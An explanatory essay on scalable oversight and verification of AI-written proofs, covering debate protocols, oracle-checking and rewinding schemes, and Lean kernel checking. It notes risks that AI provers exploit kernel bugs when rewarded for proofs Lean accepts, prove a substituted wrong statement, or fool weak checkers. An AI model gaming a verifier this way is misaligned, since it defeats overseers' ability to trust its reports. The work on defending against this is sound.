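*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side can win with a reasonable amount of computation, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially more. The protocols also work when the system under review makes random choices.

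However, a debater must write out the complete argument in steps that a human could judge. Bob can then examine every step, so Alice cannot hide an error behind claims that she never has to expand. This loses the main advantage of the prime-counting debate, where Alice expanded only the ranges that Bob disputed. The extra writing may be worthwhile in mathematics, since AI systems can easily write very long proofs and the judge still reads only the disputed step. This approach doesn't help if the complete argument is too long even for the AI systems to write or read.

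Prover–estimator debate, described in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), still follows a short path through the argument but changes Bob's job. Alice splits her claim into smaller claims, and Bob assigns each a probability of being true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

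In the RSA-2048 example, Bob could say that the factor is equally likely to be in either range. To beat him, Alice would have to show that one of his probabilities is wrong, which she can't do without knowing something about where the factor is. If neither side can find the flaw, Bob wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob using roughly as much computation as a dishonest Alice can win against her on average.

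An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion. Long proofs often fail this condition. Suppose a valid proof needs 1,000 claims to be true and Bob gives each a probability of 99.9 per cent. If he treats them as independent, the chance that all are true is only 37 per cent. Alice knows that each claim is certain, but she can show only that each of Bob's probabilities is 0.1 percentage points too low, which is too small a difference to win the debate.

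The protocol therefore rejects some correct proofs rather than accept false ones. A mathematician could try to reorganize a proof into a stable form, but nobody has shown that most proofs have one. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error, then became co-authors. The corrected version appeared in July 2026.

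Even a sound debate protocol would be only part of a case for trusting an AI system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out an argument that an AI system doing research inside a company will not sabotage the work. The argument requires that the system has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest after training, and that its users can tolerate some errors. The last condition is hard to meet in mathematics, where one error can invalidate a proof.

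### Experiments with weaker judges

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels. One debater argued for the correct digit and another for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4 per cent without debate to 88.9 per cent with it. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not change them, so every pixel the judge saw was accurate.

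Experiments on reading comprehension gave similar results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), people debated questions about stories that the judges could not read in full. Human judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 per cent when they heard a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024), the debaters were AIs. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time with debate and 60 per cent without it. AI judges weaker than the debaters were right 76 per cent of the time with debate and 48 per cent without it.

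*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions that included mathematics, programming and logic. AI judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who argued for a randomly assigned answer. But compared with letting the judge answer directly, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On the other tasks, including mathematics, the results were mixed.

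This difference matters for checking proofs because a quotation from a hidden story gives the judge new information that takes no special skill to use. A mathematics judge already has the whole problem and needs help with the reasoning, which is what the debaters disagree about. Stronger debaters would not remove this difficulty, although all the models in these experiments are now old and their accuracy figures are a poor guide to current systems.

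More recent work gives other reasons for caution. Engels and colleagues estimate that a judge much weaker than the debaters would do barely better than chance. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes a way to study the effect of rhetoric, in which a model writes a debater's turn from a fixed plan of evidence and conclusions while a separate plan controls only the style. Style may also sway judges of proofs, since careful routine steps can make a reader trust the hard ones.

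If both debaters give wrong answers during training, as may often happen on hard mathematics, the judge still has to choose a winner, and it isn't clear which choice would push the model towards the truth. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by FAR.AI, calls this question underexplored and expects that training for debate may take much more human effort and computing power. None of these experiments tested whether a judge could use debate to check a research-level proof.

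### Checking without an honest opponent

Chen and colleagues asked whether a checker could do without Bob. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already proved that no method with few oracle calls works for every computation. The obstacle, as Goldwasser and Kalai (2026) explain in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, is that one false oracle answer can change the result while every other step remains correct, and a checker who tests only a few answers will probably miss it.

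Chen and colleagues therefore limit their main method to robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a share ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose a computation uses an expert's answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions to determine whether most are yes. If 700 answers are yes, a dishonest prover who wants to reverse the result has to falsify 200 of them. A checker who asks the expert 30 of the questions again, chosen at random, would miss all the false answers only 0.12 per cent of the time.

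The same calculation works for any robust computation. If the prover claims a wrong output, more than a share ε of its oracle answers must be false. The probability that t random tests miss all of them is at most

(1 − ε)ᵗ ≤ e^(−εt)

With t = 3/ε, this is less than 5 per cent. As in an audit of randomly chosen proofs, the number of tests depends only on ε and the risk the checker will accept, not on the size of the computation.

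Random tests work only if the prover has fixed all its answers before it learns which ones the checker will test. In one of Chen and colleagues' protocols, the prover first sends a hash of all the questions and answers, a short fingerprint that makes it practically impossible to change them later. It then gives a short cryptographic proof that the computation produces the claimed output from those answers. The checker picks 2/ε answers at random and compares them with the oracle's. The checker misses the false answers at most 13.5 per cent of the time, and repeating the tests lowers the risk.

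### Rewinding the prover

Whoever runs an AI prover can save its state and restore it later, which no one can do with a human witness. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability in place of cryptography. The checker asks a question, restores the prover to its earlier state and asks a different question. The prover has no memory of the first exchange, so it can't adjust its second answer to fit its first.

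Barnes and Christiano had used saved copies in a similar way to deal with ambiguity. Suppose a proof says that a family of functions is bounded. This could mean that one bound covers the whole family or that each function has its own. The checker can question a separate fresh copy of the prover about each place where the proof uses the statement. If the prover relies on different meanings in different places, the copies' answers are likely to contradict one another.

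The full protocol has three stages:

1. The prover runs the computation and fixes an encoded record of it, including every answer it claims to have received from the oracle.
2. The checker reads the record in a few places to confirm that the computation gives the claimed output from those answers, and restores the prover before each reading.
3. The checker picks some of the recorded oracle answers at random and puts the same questions to the real oracle.

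The basic version accepts a wrong output with probability at most 1/3, and repeating it makes this probability as small as the checker likes. The guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Cryptographic protocols instead rely on the assumption that certain problems are hard to solve, and Guan and colleagues question whether this is prudent while AI is bringing such assumptions under increasing scrutiny.

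Rewinding fails if the prover can keep notes somewhere that the checker doesn't restore. The checker must also control the machine that runs the model. A journal that receives a finished proof from an AI company doesn't have that control unless the company lets the journal run the model, as First Proof required in its second round.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on handwritten digits, in a setting based on the 2018 debate experiment. The oracle was a classifier that received six random pixels of an image and reported whether it detected a given digit. It identified the correct digit only 59.4 per cent of the time. The computation ran the classifier on many different six-pixel views of the same image, from 256 (2⁸) to about 67 million (2²⁶), and took a majority vote.

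The checker needed a median of about 76 oracle calls, and between 74 and 80 at every size, because the typical value of ε stayed close to 0.3. With ε = 0.3, 80 random tests bring the chance of missing the false answers below one in two trillion. At the largest size, the checker made 840,000 times fewer oracle calls than the full computation and took about an eighth of the time. The prover took about 60 times as long as the full computation.

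This test measured how much work the protocol took with honest provers. Guan and colleagues also chose 50 images for which the vote was fairly clear at the smallest size. They point out that a checker could estimate a majority vote without a prover by looking at about as many random views itself. The protocol becomes useful when a computation does more than count the answers, or when later questions depend on earlier answers, but the experiment did not include such cases.

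### Why an ordinary proof is not robust

Suppose an AI system asks an expert about each of the 400 steps of a proof and accepts the proof only if every answer is "valid". If one step is wrong, a dishonest prover has to falsify only one of the 400 answers. ε must therefore be below 1/400, so 3/ε is more than 1,200 tests, over three times the number of steps, and the checker saves nothing compared with asking the expert about every step.

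Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against an expert's occasional mistake, but it doesn't solve the problem with proofs. If five experts judge each of the 400 steps, the prover has to falsify only three of the 2,000 answers to change the verdict on one step. These are 0.15 per cent of the answers, so they are even harder to find by random testing.

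A better kind of redundancy spreads each answer over the whole record. Suppose a proof has three steps and the second is invalid. If 1 marks a valid step and 0 an invalid one, the true answers are 1, 0, 1. The quadratic (x − 2)² takes these values at x = 1, 2 and 3. A prover who falsely reports 1, 1, 1 has to use a different curve, the constant 1. The two curves agree at only two of the 1,000 whole-number points from x = 1 to x = 1,000. A checker who knew the true value at one random point would catch the lie 99.8 per cent of the time.

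But the checker has no quick way to learn that value, which is 172,225 at x = 417, because nobody can work it out without first judging all three steps. Chen and colleagues' protocol needs only one oracle call and no robustness condition, but the oracle must be a polynomial of fairly low degree and must answer at points like this one, which correspond to no step. Someone who holds a whole database can compute such values from its entries, but a mathematician who can say whether step 2 is valid has no answer to a question about "step 417" of a three-step proof.

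The encoding in the rewinding protocol has the same limit. It exposes a false calculation, but if the prover invents an expert's answer and calculates correctly from it, the record is consistent, and only asking the expert directly will reveal the lie.

Formal proofs avoid this difficulty because fixed rules, rather than human judgment, decide whether each step is valid. The prover can therefore encode how the rules apply along with the steps themselves. Research on probabilistically checkable proofs in the early 1990s showed that a checker can reject an invalid proof with high probability after reading only a few places in such an encoding. The checker still has to know that the formal statement expresses the intended claim.

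For informal proofs, another option is to stop the prover from inventing answers. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) have the oracle digitally sign each question and answer. If a referee signs the judgment "step 212 follows from lemma 9", the prover can't change it or forge another in the referee's name. The method doesn't require an honest opponent or a robust computation. Goldwasser and Kalai show that a prover can also keep a short certificate of a long computation that uses signed answers, and update it after each step. Anyone can check the certificate without asking the experts again.

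However, signatures don't reduce the work of the first review, because an expert still has to judge all 400 steps before the prover can produce the certificate. Signatures save work later, when an editor or another research team wants to confirm that the review took place and that the proof passed. A signature also can't show that the expert was right, so if the expert wrongly approves a step, the certificate includes that mistake.

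All of these protocols also assume that the checker can describe the full check in advance, even if it is too long to carry out. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when the checker can't describe it. This is common in refereeing, where an expert may not know what a proof needs to establish until they understand the idea behind it.

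## What does a machine-checked proof establish?

When Lean's kernel accepts a formal proof, the formal statement follows from a short list of axioms, as long as the checking software works correctly. Nobody has to judge the individual steps, so a proof with millions of steps may need no more expert reading than one with 400. People still have to check the statement and decide how far they trust the software.

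### How Lean checks a proof

Here is the claim that the sum of two odd numbers is even, with a complete proof in Lean:

```
import Mathlib

theorem odd_sum (m n : ℕ) (hm : Odd m) (hn : Odd n) : Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b + 1, by omega⟩
```

The statement is everything between the name `odd_sum` and the symbol `:=`. It means that, for whole numbers m and n, if m is odd (`hm`) and n is odd (`hn`), then m + n is even. Mathlib defines a number as `Odd` if it equals 2a + 1 for some whole number a, and as `Even` if it equals r + r for some whole number r.

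The proof comes after `:=`. Its first two lines unpack the assumptions to get a number a with m = 2a + 1 and a number b with n = 2b + 1. The last line gives a + b + 1 as the value of r and calls `omega`, a program for simple whole-number arithmetic, to prove that m + n = r + r.

Lean turns these lines into a proof term, a single expression that contains the whole argument. The kernel treats a statement as a type, like "whole number" or "list of names" in other programming languages, and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof that m + n is even is a pair: a number r and a proof that m + n = r + r. The kernel checks that each part of the term has the type its place requires. If we had proposed a + b for r instead of a + b + 1, no proof could fill the second half of the pair, and Lean would report an error.

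The kernel checks only the finished proof term, so `omega` and other programs that help to find proofs do not have to be correct. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* explains that these programs could be full of bugs and the kernel would still reject any invalid proof they generated. The same is true of an AI prover, even one that guesses, copies or searches at random.

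This kind of checking rules out several errors that experts have found in informal proofs. The bogus proof that 2 = 1 would fail because Mathlib's cancellation theorem is a function that takes as input a proof that the cancelled factor is not zero. Invented and overstated citations like those in First Proof would also fail, because a Lean proof can use only theorems that are in the project or its libraries, and it must prove the conditions of each theorem it uses. A Lean proof also can't skip a hard step by calling it a "standard argument".

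Once a proof has been machine-checked, other mathematicians can build on the result without rereading the proof. According to lecture notes from MIT (2026), they don't even need to understand it, because Lean checks that they apply the theorem correctly. The Simons Foundation says this eases a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally verify every result that new work relies on.

### Missing proofs and axioms

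Lean also lets an author write `sorry` in place of a proof and fill the gap later. Until then, Lean accepts the theorem with a warning. *The Math Is Haunted* (overreacted, 2025) introduces Lean with a theorem that 2 = 2 whose entire proof is `sorry`. Lean would give the same warning, and no error, for a theorem that 2 = 3.

`sorry` works by adding an axiom, meaning a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Authors can also add axioms of their own, and somebody who declared the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could "prove" it in one line. The command `#print axioms` exposes both tricks by listing every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three:

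- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets us treat related objects as equal, as we treat 1/2 and 2/4 when we build fractions out of pairs of whole numbers.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that has one. Lean uses it to derive the rule that every statement is either true or false.

### Four questions to ask about Lean code

AI companies now publish Lean code in quantities that nobody could read. Of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, a little under half came with some. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, wrote a guide to judging such code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It consists of four questions:

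1. Does the formal statement match the original claim?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a flaw in the checker?

On 12 November Buzzard noted that for many of OpenAI's papers nobody had yet answered all four questions, although there was no reason to expect a failure on any of them. Someone who knows the subject has to decide whether the statement matches the claim. Software can do most of the checking for the other three questions.

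Compiling the code can be hard for a large project. In September 2026 Anthropic formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean and asked Buzzard to look at it. Lean code can run other programs while it compiles and could in principle delete a user's files, so Buzzard put the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer. The machine soon ran out of memory. Buzzard told Anthropic that he couldn't give a verdict until the code compiled, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which was enough.

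Lean code that compiles may still prove something other than what it appears to prove, because authors can invent their own notation and commands, and a large project can contain its own version of a standard definition. Writing a short "challenge" file is safer than just reading the theorem. The file imports only a trusted library and contains the intended statement, with `sorry` in place of a proof. A program such as Comparator then checks that the project proves exactly that statement.

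Even four good answers do not show that an accompanying paper is right. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof of a result on the equations of fluid flow with the company's Lean proof, and argues that the two do not correspond. An AI system that translates a written proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the code, and it may do this by replacing a faulty step with a different argument. The formal theorem is then proved, but readers of the written proof may still rely on the faulty step.

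### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

For the Riemann hypothesis, there was no paper to compare, because Levent Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code. He said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, but later said that figure was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages. First Proof's referees spent roughly five hours on at most 12 pages. At that pace, one person would need at least 25,000 hours to read the proof, or more than 12 years of full-time work.

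The software checks took about a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran many of them on the day of the release and posted the results as they came in. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules (separate files of Lean code) compiled without an error. By the next day dozens of other people had also compiled the project, and the Lean and Mathlib communities report that all of them obtained the same raw proof file. This shows that the proof did not work only on one unusual machine, and that everyone was checking the same proof.

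The next task was to confirm what the code proves. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that if the zeta function ζ(s) equals 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition excludes s = 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere.

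Alpöge's main file contains this theorem and four others, including the corresponding statement for a larger family, the Dirichlet L-functions. Sutherland found that all five depend only on the three standard axioms and that the project declares no axioms of its own. The copies of Mathlib and its supporting libraries, 8,700 files in total, matched the official ones byte for byte, so nobody had changed a definition in them. Members of the community wrote a challenge file with the five statements, and Comparator and a second, independent program both confirmed that the project proves exactly those statements.

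That left the possibility of a flaw in the checker. To reduce this risk, people checked the proof with several kernels written by different programmers. Most of these checks used an export of the proof, a file that contains the raw proof terms as data. Nothing in the export is executed as a program, so any malicious code in the Lean source could not have run during these checks. The export is 61.6 gigabytes and contains about 1.5 million declarations (definitions and theorems).

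| Check on 20 November | Result | Finished (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation of all modules | No errors | 16:43 |
| Official kernel, module by module | Accepted all | About 18:17 |
| nanoda, on the export | Accepted | 19:05 |
| con-leche, on the export | Accepted | 21:19 |
| lean4lean, module by module | Accepted all | About 21:55 |
| Official kernel, on the export | Still running | – |

nanoda, a kernel written in the language Rust, took 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 processor threads. con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64. The official kernel uses a single thread and was much slower on the exported file.

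Two of the runs needed some interpretation. lean4lean stopped on five modules because they exceeded its default step limit, and it accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. An older version of con-leche gave no verdict because it did not support one kind of definition in the proof, but a newer version supported it and accepted everything. Neither checker found an invalid step. A reviewer who sees only "failed" in a log needs to find out whether the program rejected the proof or could not finish.

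The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof at 13:55 UTC on 21 November, about 21 hours after Sutherland's compilation finished. By then the official kernel and several third-party checkers had also accepted the exported proof.

Besides its part in the proof, Claude wrote con-leche under human supervision, and Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This would be a conflict of interest with human referees, but it matters much less here because other people wrote the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean, and dozens of people compiled the project for themselves.

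In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, objects that believing a theorem because Lean has verified it is "basically an appeal to authority". That seems right for anyone who has not run the check, but this authority is unusually easy to test. Anyone with 50 gigabytes of memory and 64 threads can download the exported proof and repeat the con-leche check in under four minutes, without help from Alpöge or Anthropic.

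### Mistakes in the kernel

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with the help of AI. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Kumar's code contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it, but only because of a bug.

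Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that should have no proof. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a kernel that accepts a proof of `False` can be made to accept any statement. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gives the history in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

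The current version of nanoda, an independent kernel, would have caught the false proof, but a version from a week earlier accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Another kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because it copies the relevant part of the official design. So a second kernel helps only if users keep it up to date, and it helps most when its author has not borrowed from the first.

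De Moura still concludes that independent checking works, since the false proof needed two different bugs in two programs. More evidence came soon afterwards, when Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the official kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity and found further mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. The developers have fixed them.

Ordinary Lean code could not trigger any of these bugs, so a mathematician who formalizes a paper in the usual way is very unlikely to prove something false by accident. The danger comes from an author, human or AI, who looks for a way around the kernel.

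In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, describes how this worry grew. For many years people had found very few bugs that could let a false theorem through. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding them, and reports of such bugs in Lean's kernels and other proof assistants spiked briefly. At the same time, AI systems were writing ever larger Lean proofs, and some people wondered whether an agent would exploit a bug rather than do the mathematics.

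As of December 2026, Breitner had not seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody explicitly asked it to, although a few publicity stunts made it look that way. This is reassuring because Breitner follows Lean's bugs closely, but it covers only attempts that somebody noticed. Developers create an incentive to exploit bugs when they use proofs that Lean accepts as a training reward. The tampering reported in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* was a way of proving the wrong statement, not an attack on the kernel. Comparing the proof with a separate challenge file guards against that kind of cheating, while checking it with independent kernels guards against bugs.

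### Is Lean's logic sound?

Even a kernel without bugs would be no use if the rules it enforces allowed someone to prove a contradiction. Mathematicians met this problem in 1901, when Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves and showed that it is a member of itself exactly when it isn't. One response was to restrict which sets exist, as modern set theory does. Another was type theory, whose grammar doesn't allow Russell's set to be written down. Lean uses a form of type theory.

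Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack equal balls, in 1998. After years of work, the referees could say only that they were 99 per cent certain of the proof, and Hales then led a project to formalize it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) points mathematicians who are used to set theory to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which translates in both directions between set theory and a close relative of Lean's type theory. The translation into set theory needs some extra axioms about very large infinite sets. Hales takes "some reassurance" from Werner's result. A contradiction in the type theory would mean a contradiction in that slightly stronger set theory, which would be a problem for all of mathematics and not just for Lean's users.

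Werner's result concerns the rules as written. It doesn't establish whether a particular kernel follows them, which requires proving a theorem about the program itself.

### A checker that comes with a proof

Breitner began working on this problem in July 2026, starting with a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. The checker handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use.

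con-leche instead comes with a single proof that covers everything it will ever accept. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes it as the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. The proof gives each type a set as its meaning and each term an element of the right set. `False` corresponds to the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, that proof would have to be an element of a set that has none, which is impossible. This deals both with programming mistakes in the checker and with the worry about Lean's logic.

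The guarantee depends on the set theory behind the model being consistent. Con-leche's proof needs an assumption like this because, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1931, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, although con-leche is there to catch the official kernel's mistakes. This apparent circularity would let a false theorem through only if the official kernel had accepted a faulty proof about con-leche and con-leche had a real bug that the false theorem happened to use.

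The remaining risk is a bug in the software con-leche depends on. A bug in the compiler, which translates con-leche into instructions for the processor, or in the code for handling very large numbers could make a correct program give a wrong answer. Breitner therefore had an AI system translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and used the tool Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The result, con-ron, is unlikely to share a compiler bug with con-leche, so a proof that passes both is well protected against such bugs. con-ron was among the checkers that accepted the Riemann hypothesis proof before the communities certified it.

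None of this makes checking slower. On all of Mathlib, con-leche executes about 30 per cent fewer instructions than the official kernel, and it finishes in about 100 seconds on eight threads. Since October, Lean has included con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean, and a single command checks a project with all of them, so users no longer have to depend on any one person's code. Programmers have also entered 36 checkers in a public collection, the Lean Kernel Arena.

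### What formalization costs

The check replaces almost all the human reading of a proof, but someone first has to produce the formal version. This used to be prohibitively slow. In 2008 Hales gave the standard benchmark as one week of work per page of a mathematics textbook. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years and has about 500,000 lines.

AI has quickly changed this, and formalization no longer takes a team of specialists several years. Hales dates the change to 2026 and gives Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as a notable case. It took 11 days and produced 13 million lines, 26 times as many as the Kepler proof. The line counts exaggerate the difference because AI systems write long-winded code. The company Math Inc. used AI to formalize a theorem on sphere packing in 24 dimensions, and pruning later cut the code from about 500,000 lines to about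 200,000.

Formalizing ordinary research papers has become practical too. Mitchell Taylor, a mathematician with limited programming experience, describes the change in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026). In February 2026 a collaborator suggested using AI to formalize their papers, and within a month they had formalized two. At first the code was very poor and formalizing a paper was far from trivial, but both problems shrank considerably over the next nine months. More than a dozen people in Taylor's field have now formalized their own papers.

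Experts need some time to learn to read Lean. Taylor attended about 10 hours of classes and reports probably being the worst student in the course, but still learning enough to check confidently that the papers were formalized correctly. This is one person's judgment of their own competence in a field they know well. If others can learn as quickly, the training takes about as long as refereeing two First Proof solutions, and a reviewer needs it only once.

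An author can formalize parts of a paper as they are finished instead of formalizing everything at the end. Taylor uses Lean for "checkpoints" in long papers on partial differential equations, which typically have five or six parts that must all fit together. Formalizing a finished part makes it safer to take risks with the next one. A reviewer could similarly ask an author to formalize only the estimate that no referee has the patience to check, though someone would still need to read the rest of the paper.

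The final check needs comparatively little computing. For the Riemann hypothesis, nanoda used at most 37 thread-hours (80 threads for 28 minutes) and con-leche used about three and a half. Memory is more of an obstacle, because the full comparison with the challenge file needs roughly 100 gigabytes, more than most personal computers have.

Projects may soon become too large for these tools. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million. A project on the general Courtade–Kumar theorem already has more than 50 million, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion. De Moura warns that exporting a whole project and having each outside kernel check it from the beginning, as is done now, does not scale to that size. Lean's developers are working on more compact export files and on kernels that can check a project incrementally.

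## Who checks that the formal statement matches the original claim?

Software can do most of the work of answering three of Kevin Buzzard's four questions about Lean code. The remaining question, statement fidelity, is whether the formal statement, with all its definitions, means the same as the original mathematical claim. The kernel cannot check this because the original claim is not part of its input.

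Small slips can change a statement completely. In the Xena guide, Buzzard gives this Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which looks right at first glance:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The formal statement means that for all whole numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. But in Lean, 0 is a whole number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake does little harm because nobody could prove the statement.

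A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. *Lean Atlas* gives the example of an AI system translating "3/2 = 1.5". If the system doesn't specify the type of number, Lean defaults to whole numbers, where division drops the remainder. The system may then state and prove that 3/2 = 1, and the kernel correctly accepts the proof.

### Two quantifiers in the Kepler conjecture

Changing the order of "for every" and "there is", which logicians call quantifiers, can turn a true statement into a false one. "For every whole number there is a larger one" is true, but "there is a whole number larger than every whole number" is false. This change is easy to miss in a long formula.

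The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture is a good example. The conjecture is that no packing of equal balls has a density above π/√18, so balls can fill at most about 74 per cent of space. The density of an infinite packing is a limit: measure the density inside a container, then let the container grow. Hales's team avoided limits in the formal statement by counting the balls in a container of radius r. If the balls have radius 1 and V is the set of their centres, the formal statement is:

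*For every packing V there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, at most πr³/√18 + cr² points of V lie within distance r of the origin.*

The first term is the number of balls that a density of π/√18 would give, and the second allows for balls near the edge. Dividing by r³ turns the bound into π/√18 + c/r. As r grows, c/r shrinks to zero, which gives the Kepler conjecture.

In this statement, c can be different for each packing. Scharf (2017), in *On a Detail in Hales's "Dense Sphere Packings"*, compares it with a stronger version:

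*There is a number c such that, for every packing V and every r ≥ 1, at most πr³/√18 + cr² points of V lie within distance r of the origin.*

The difference matters for finite packings. Suppose V contains 1,000 balls. In the weaker version we can choose c = 1,000, which makes the bound greater than 1,000 for every r ≥ 1, however the balls are arranged. The weaker version therefore doesn't limit how many balls fit into a given container. In the stronger version we have to choose c before we know the packing, so we can't choose it to suit the number of balls.

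Scharf went through the written proof to find a single c that works for every packing. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) gives the value as 24,373 and notes that it is not the best possible. With this value, the bound on the density stays above 100 per cent until the container is about 94,000 times as wide as a ball.

The formal statement is faithful to the Kepler conjecture, because the conjecture is about infinite packings and the weaker version is enough for it. Kallel and El Louadi are therefore too harsh when they present the weaker version as a mismatch and write that the intended statement requires a single constant. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) also acknowledge in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* that they formalized the weaker version. But anyone who cites the formal proof for a bound on finite containers is relying on Scharf's calculation,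 which no software has checked.

### Few pages, many definitions

Kallel and El Louadi measured how much Lean code a person has to read to check that the formal statements of OpenAI's ten results from August 2026 match the original claims. The proofs take up 20.6 megabytes, while the statements, which OpenAI put in separate files, take up only 55.6 kilobytes. A reviewer making this check can therefore skip more than 99.7 per cent of the code.

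The part left to check is short but not easy. The 12 statement files contain 38 theorems and 218 local definitions, which the project supplies itself instead of taking from Mathlib. The file on spherical codes has 60 local definitions for four theorems. The file on the closest vector problem has 40, including its own version of a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer). Others are much simpler, such as the file on Ramsey numbers, which has only three.

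Many people have read and used Mathlib's definitions, so mistakes in them tend to be found. Local definitions haven't had that scrutiny, so the reviewer has to compare each one with its standard meaning. A mistake in any of them could change what a theorem means. Checking 218 definitions at ten minutes each would take about 36 hours, and some, such as the definition of a group von Neumann algebra, would probably take much longer than ten minutes.

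Reviewers who read only the formal statement also lose a check they used to get from reading the proof. A referee who follows a proof line by line sees how the argument uses each definition, and may notice that a condition is never used or that a hard step has become suspiciously easy.

OpenAI recorded the ten formalizations as "agent-reviewed", so the recorded reviewer was an AI system. Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that people may also have read the statements without recording it. According to OpenAI, the same model found the arguments and formalized them, so both versions could contain the same misreading.

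Some formal statements are much longer than these because Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement imports more than 250,000 lines of a library, and the definitions that give the theorem its meaning take up about 5,600 lines spread through that library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list.

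### Six kinds of mismatch

Kallel and El Louadi sort possible mismatches into six kinds, which a reviewer can use as a checklist.

| Kind of mismatch | What to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifier order | Whether a quantity may depend on something it should not depend on | The number c in the Kepler proof |
| Substitute claim | Whether the formalized claim really implies the original one | Finite containers in place of a limit |
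| Local definition | Whether the project's own definition agrees with the standard one | The 218 definitions in OpenAI's files |
| Restricted range | Whether the statement covers every object that it should | Property (T) in the Connes file |
| Doubtful condition | Whether the constructed object really meets a condition | The dispute over Connes's conjecture |
| Encoding | Whether the project's model of computation is the usual one | Hardness of the closest vector problem |

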